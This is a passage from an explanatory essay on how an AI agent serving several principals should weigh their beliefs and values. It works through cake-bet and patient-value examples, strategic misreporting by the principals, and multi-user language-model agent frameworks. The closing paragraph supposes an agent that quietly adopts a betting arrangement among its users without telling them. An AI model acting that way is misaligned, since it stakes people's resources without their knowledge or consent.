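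In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob truthfully reports a 10% chance of red, and Alice reports 50% instead of the 90% she believes. If the cake is red, her weight becomes five times Bob's, so she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is still more than half of Bob's, so the robot halves the cake instead of giving it all to him. She then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 under her real beliefs. Any report between 20% and 55% would give her the same result. The table lists Alice's expected utility, then Bob's, each calculated from their real beliefs.

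| | Bob reports 10% | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

Alice does better by reporting 50% whichever of these reports Bob makes, and the same is true of Bob. If both do so, the weights never change and the robot always halves the cake. An observer with equal weights would have chosen this outcome too, but both Alice and Bob would have preferred the bet they would have got by reporting honestly.

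The referee's argument works better in a large market. A trader with logarithmic utility who can't influence prices does best by investing according to their real beliefs, but with only two principals, each report changes the terms of the bet. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere and both had logarithmic utility, Alice's best report against an honest Bob would be about 63%.

This can't happen if beliefs are common knowledge, because Bob would know that Alice was lying. But a second referee considered that assumption impractical, because people may be unwilling to reveal their beliefs or unable to state them precisely enough. The referee who thought cheating wouldn't benefit the cheater also pointed out that people often can't give exact probabilities, and listed planning methods that work with imprecise ones.

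Critch and Russell weaken the assumption slightly in a footnote, requiring only that the principals have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the agent can't mediate in some way. They suggest that future systems could help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to the weights. This might benefit both sides. If Alice is confident because she has seen the recipe, she could show it to Bob in return for a larger starting weight. The extra weight would fairly compensate her for sharing the information, and would replace a bet that Bob would have made without it.

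The same difficulty arises with preferences in AI alignment. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), people may report their preferences strategically to influence a shared model, so aligning a model with several parties is partly a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when people act in their own interest. A system with shifting weights would have to elicit honest reports of both beliefs and preferences.

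### What if people prefer a fair split?

The second referee also doubted that people would want a Pareto-optimal policy at all, writing that in practice they often favour a fair arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. The cake bet seems fair in that it offers both sides an expected 27, but it will leave one of them with nothing, and people may care about that too.

Suppose Alice and Bob each dislike an unequal result enough to take 8 off their utility, whoever gains from it. Getting the whole cake is then worth 22 to each, getting none is worth −8, and the bet has an expected value of 19, so both now prefer to split. With equal starting weights, Critch's agent also splits the cake. It would give one person the whole cake only if that person's weight were more than 14 times the other's, and a single observation changes the ratio only by a factor of 9. The theorem can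 therefore accommodate a preference for equality if the principals include it in their utility functions.

A dislike of lopsided outcomes prevents the bet only if it is strong and affects winners too. If only the loser minds, and losing is worth −30 instead of 0, the bet is still worth 24 to each person, because each is 90% sure of winning. People who would regret a lopsided outcome may therefore still agree to a bet that leads to one.

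### When the principals are guesses about one person

The same mathematics applies if the "principals" are rival hypotheses about what one person values. Desai and colleagues remark that the agent's belief about the hidden coin is exactly its belief about which utility function is "correct". This can be literally true when there is one person, though not when there are two. In the one-person case, each hypothesis comes with a model of the world, so learning a fact about the world can change the agent's view of what the person wanted.

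In the earlier example, the doctor doesn't know whether the unconscious patient cared most about living long or living without pain. The doctor also doesn't know whether a new operation works 90% or 30% of the time. Suppose the doctor's software considers only two hypotheses. In the first, the patient wanted a long life and the operation works 90% of the time. In the second, the patient wanted comfort and the operation works 30% of the time. If the operation succeeds on someone else, the weight on a long life rises from 50% to 75%.

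Another patient's operation gives no information about this patient. The weight on a long life changed only because two of the four combinations were left out. If the doctor starts with all four and considers them equally likely, the operation changes the estimated success rate but leaves the weight on a long life at 50%.

Now suppose the patient was a nurse who knew the hospital's results and declined this operation ten years ago. If she cared most about comfort, there was an 80% chance she would decline, however well the operation worked. If she cared most about a long life, the chance was 80% if the operation usually failed but only 10% if it usually worked. The table shows the doctor's probability that she cared most about a long life.

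| Result of an operation on someone else | Two stories only | All four combinations | All four, given her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| success | 75% | 50% | 26% |
| failure | 12.5% | 50% | 47% |

In the last column, other people's operations are evidence about her values. A success suggests that the operation worked well all along, so a well-informed nurse who wanted a long life would probably have accepted it. The software with two stories moves the weight in the wrong direction.

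A doctor can test for the problem by including every combination of values and world models and estimating how likely each one is. If a fact still changes the weight on values, some link between the fact and the values must explain it. For example, the patient may have known the success rate when she refused. If she didn't know it, the rate would be no evidence of why she refused.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a related problem for AI assistants that form their own beliefs about the world and infer only a person's tastes from their choices. Even an assistant that infers the right tastes may decide differently from the person, because their beliefs differ. An assistant can also get the tastes wrong. If the nurse had thought the operation usually failed, an assistant that assumed she knew it usually succeeded would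 misread her refusal as a wish for comfort.

Witnesses are an intermediate case. Suppose a patient's sister says the patient wanted a long life, and her brother says the patient wanted comfort. Each also predicts what the patient's diary will show about her daily habits, and the sister's predictions are much better. The doctor can reasonably trust the sister more about the patient's values, since someone who knew the patient well would probably be right about both her habits and her values. If the sister had been better only at predicting the weather, the doctor would have no such reason to trust her more.

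Alice and Bob each hold both the beliefs and the values attributed to them, so pairing the two isn't a modelling mistake. But a red cake is still no evidence about what Bob deserves.

In some models, beliefs and values can't be separated. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a group of smaller agents and, in one part, sets each agent's welfare at an outcome equal to the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. When the group combines these probabilities geometrically, the members can't all benefit if there are only two possible outcomes, but with three or more, there are always cases in which they all do. By contrast, Alice and Bob can both expect to gain from a cake with only two possible colours, because what they want doesn't depend on what they predict.

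### AI systems with several users

AI systems that answer to several people are becoming common, but research on them has concentrated on disagreements about what to do. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that serves several users as independent principals, each with a utility function that reflects their role, preferences, privacy constraints and tasks. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) combine the preferences of people who have different reward functions but share one decision process. They adapt voting rules to this setting by measuring what share of all possible policies a person would rank below a given one. Because the facts are the same for everyone in this setting, such a vote can't settle disagreements about them.

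Some systems fix priority by rank. *Harness-MU* (2026), a framework for language-model agents with many users, requires the agent to follow the organisation's hierarchy, and the core goals of the highest-ranking active users constrain everything it does. A manager whose forecasts keep failing loses no priority. By the standard of Critch's theorem, this forgoes bets that the manager and the staff would both want to make. But it avoids most of the trouble described above, because nobody gains priority by distorting a forecast and nobody has to give up priority after losing a bet.

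Other writers would drop the weighted sum altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that bargaining and social contracts are politically more workable than adding up preferences when people's values are diverse and contested. It also mentions in a footnote, citing Critch and Russell, that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, still sees alignment from human feedback as a problem of finding fair principles for combining diverse judgements.

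A shared assistant could make the choice explicit by asking its users whether they want to bet. Suppose a company's sales team expects a product to succeed and its engineers expect it to fail. They could agree in advance that the team with the better forecast will get priority in next year's budget. Each team would know what it could lose, and either could refuse. If an agent inferred the same arrangement from the teams' stated beliefs and adopted it without telling them, they would be risking their budgets without knowing it.
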